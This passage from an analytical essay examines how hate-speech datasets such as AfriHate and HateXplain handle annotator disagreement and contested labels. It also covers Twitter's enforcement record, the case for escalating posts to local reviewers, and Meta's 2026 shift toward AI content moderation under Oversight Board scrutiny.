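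AfriHate's annotators could label a tweet hate, abusive, neutral or "Indeterminate". "Indeterminate" was for tweets in the wrong language, which Muhammad and colleagues later excluded. AfriHate had no label for a tweet in the right language that an annotator couldn't understand. "Neutral" meant neither hateful nor abusive, so a puzzled annotator would probably have chosen it, and a researcher can't distinguish those votes from confident neutral votes.

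AfriHate also needed a rule for ties, because in some languages four people labelled each tweet. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report that in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yoruba, a tweet was recorded as hate if the labels split two-to-two and one of the two labels was hate. A cautious moderator might prefer that rule, but it raises the recorded amount of hate in those five languages, which makes comparisons with the other languages less reliable. Muhammad and colleagues published the individual annotations, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

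For their audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues had annotators discuss any tweet without a majority label until they agreed on one. The study's first author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hate, and corrected some labels. This makes the labels more consistent with Twitter's policy, but it gives one person the final decision on tweets in eight languages. It also means that if all three annotators missed a hateful allusion, nobody would review the tweet.

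### Training on disputed labels

Disputed posts can make up too much of a dataset for its builder to ignore safely. In HateXplain, three annotators labeled each post, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*.

The study tested whether a classifier benefits from being trained on the disagreement. It trained one version of BERT on majority labels and another on vote shares, so that a two-to-one split became 67% and 33%. A third version learned to predict the labels of 106 individual annotators and averaged its predictions.

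| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Shares of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

The last column covers errors on posts where the annotators split between hate and offensive. Keeping the votes lowered the classifiers' confidence in their wrong answers on disputed posts, though it didn't make them more accurate. The lower confidence could be useful on a platform that passes uncertain posts to people, because a post mislabeled with 71% confidence is less likely to be passed on.

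The accuracy test was harsh on the two alternatives because it counted the majority label as correct for all three versions. A classifier that predicted the outvoted annotator's label was always marked wrong, even though three other annotators might have produced a different majority. The paper concludes that builders should change the annotation, for example by replacing the line between hate and offensive with a scale of harm. That may help with posts near the line, but not with the ferry comment, which an outsider would place at the harmless end of any scale.

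The paper attributes these disagreements to different thresholds, based on the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. In 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hate or offensive, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. This is good evidence against careless reading, but much weaker evidence that both people understood the post, because two readers could highlight the same slur when only one of them knows whom it refers to.

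Belay and colleagues grouped annotators instead of treating each one separately. They measured how often each pair agreed on the posts both had labelled, clustered annotators who tended to agree, and took a majority vote within each cluster. They then trained a single model to predict every cluster's label and used the majority of its predictions as the final label.

Grouping annotators by agreement could help with a word like "aboki". If northern and southern Nigerians read it differently, they might end up in separate clusters even if nobody recorded where they lived. But the clusters depend on agreement across all posts, most of which don't need local knowledge, so the method may mainly separate strict annotators from lenient ones.

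On 13 hate speech datasets, 12 of them from AfriHate and one in English, average macro F1 was 61.2 for models trained on majority labels and 73.9 for the best of the new methods. Three details make this gain less impressive than it looks:

- Two of the majority-vote models seem to have learned almost nothing. The English one scored 47.4, and a model that called every post non-hate would have scored about 47.5. The Zulu one scored 21.0, which is also close to the score for giving every tweet the same label. Without these two datasets, the averages are 66.1 and 72.5, so the gain shrinks from about 13 points to six.
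- In seven of the languages, every annotator had labelled every tweet, so each person simply became a cluster. In the six datasets where the team did group annotators, the same type of model averaged 71.5 with a separate output for each annotator and 72.1 with one for each cluster. Keeping annotators' labels separate therefore accounted for most of the improvement.
- The pooled majority label was still the right answer in the test. A model that predicts this label better will also reproduce its mistakes more faithfully, including the "non-hate" on the ferry comment.

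In HateXplain, modelling annotators separately gave an overall accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 69.1% for majority labels, so even the smaller gain may not carry over to other datasets.

### Sending posts to a local reviewer

A "cannot judge" label is most useful if a platform acts on it. One way to do so is escalation, in which software or a general reviewer passes a difficult post to someone better placed to judge it. For the ferry comment, that would be a reviewer from the island who can see the news story, the date and the replies. The reviewer could decide whether the comment breaks the rules and record the fact that settled the question, so that other reviewers and later classifiers can use it.

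Muhammad and colleagues give two reasons for involving local people in moderation as well as in labelling. In parts of the Global South, platforms have taken no action against hate campaigns targeting minorities, and have censored harmless posts because software matched keywords regardless of context. A local reviewer can correct both mistakes, but only in posts they are shown.

The ferry comment might never get that far. A classifier trained on the pooled majority would probably give it a low hate score with high confidence, and an outside reviewer would have no reason to doubt the result. A platform therefore needs ways to escalate posts even when the classifier is confident. It could send local reviewers any post that several users in the country have reported or that mentions a name or place on a locally maintained list, plus a random sample of the rest. The reviewers also need clear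 rules about indirect attacks, since Meta's Croatian-speaking moderators left the Knin cartoon up despite their local knowledge.

### Enforcement on Twitter and the cost of review

Tonneau and colleagues audited tweets from September 2022 and checked five months later what had happened to them. About 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Users had deleted some of the others themselves, and Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Hateful tweets were 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than other tweets, depending on how they were compared. For scams, the difference was 29 points. Calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hate.

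Obscure references are unlikely to explain much of this. Most of the annotators had recognised these tweets as hateful from the text alone, so the audit mainly measures how Twitter handled hate that a native speaker can see. It may leave out hate that depends on a missing thread or a little-known event.

The study also estimated what better enforcement would cost. No classifier could reliably separate hateful tweets from the rest, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest classifier scores. Reviewers could therefore start with the tweets that had the highest combination of score and engagement (likes, replies and shares). In the simulation, three people reviewed each tweet, and each person read 100 tweets an hour. Reviewers of English tweets were paid $20 an hour, so one decision cost 60 cents.

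With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across six languages, but very little in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. In German, it would have cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because moderation is technically impossible.

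That conclusion is convincing for hate in general but less so for posts that need local interpretation. The system uses a cheap ranking to choose which posts people read, and a comment like the one about the ferry would probably rank too low to be read. The estimate also calculates the cost of reviewers by language, on the assumption that three English speakers can judge an English tweet from anywhere. A platform that sent South African tweets to South Africans would need many smaller teams, some without enough work to fill a shift.

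The audit gives some evidence that such teams would be worth having. In addition to using a worldwide sample of English tweets, the researchers had separate panels label English tweets from four countries.

| Sample of English tweets | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Worldwide | 0.42 |
| Kenya | 0.51 |
| Nigeria | 0.53 |
| India | 0.63 |
| United States | 0.64 |

Agreement was higher in every single-country sample than in the worldwide one. Among the other languages, it was highest in Turkish and German, whose users mostly write from one or two countries, and lowest in Spanish and Portuguese, whose users write from many. This pattern is what we would expect if annotators understand tweets from one familiar country better than tweets from everywhere. But Indonesian, with a kappa of 0.43, doesn't fit the pattern, and each sample had only three annotators and its own mixture of tweets, so other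 differences could have produced it.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers. It said it would deploy each system only once that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

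Meta also said the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. If so, they could help in countries where Meta has few reviewers. But the early results in the announcement are about scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. They don't cover hate speech or compare countries, so they don't show how the systems handle a post like the ferry comment.

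By June, Meta said that AI was doing 50% of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company wanted AI to take over more than 90% of review for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

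According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's moderation systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts they should leave up. The employees also said that some teams had shrunk to half their former size and that users found it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against content that broke its rules, and found 10% more violations.

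Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts, 60 of them on posts that need local knowledge. An AI system that made 120 mistakes on those posts and 750 on the rest would make 870 in total, which is 13% fewer, despite making twice as many on the posts that need local knowledge. Separate results by country and type of violation would show whether anything like this is happening.

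The Oversight Board is now studying the change. When Meta announced its plans, the Board welcomed the possibility of better moderation in languages with little training data, but warned that language models handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly. On 1 October it opened a public consultation (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026) on how platforms should decide which posts to escalate to people, how models can take context into account without inventing it, how well they work in languages with little data, and how outsiders should test them. CyberWell (2026), an organisation that monitors online antisemitism, responded that interpreting posts in context is a persistent problem.

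The Board plans to publish guidance for all companies that use language models this way. Its research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system, which independent researchers generally don't have. Local annotators could help test such a system by labelling a random sample of posts from their own country before seeing the system's decisions. They would see the thread around each post and could abstain.
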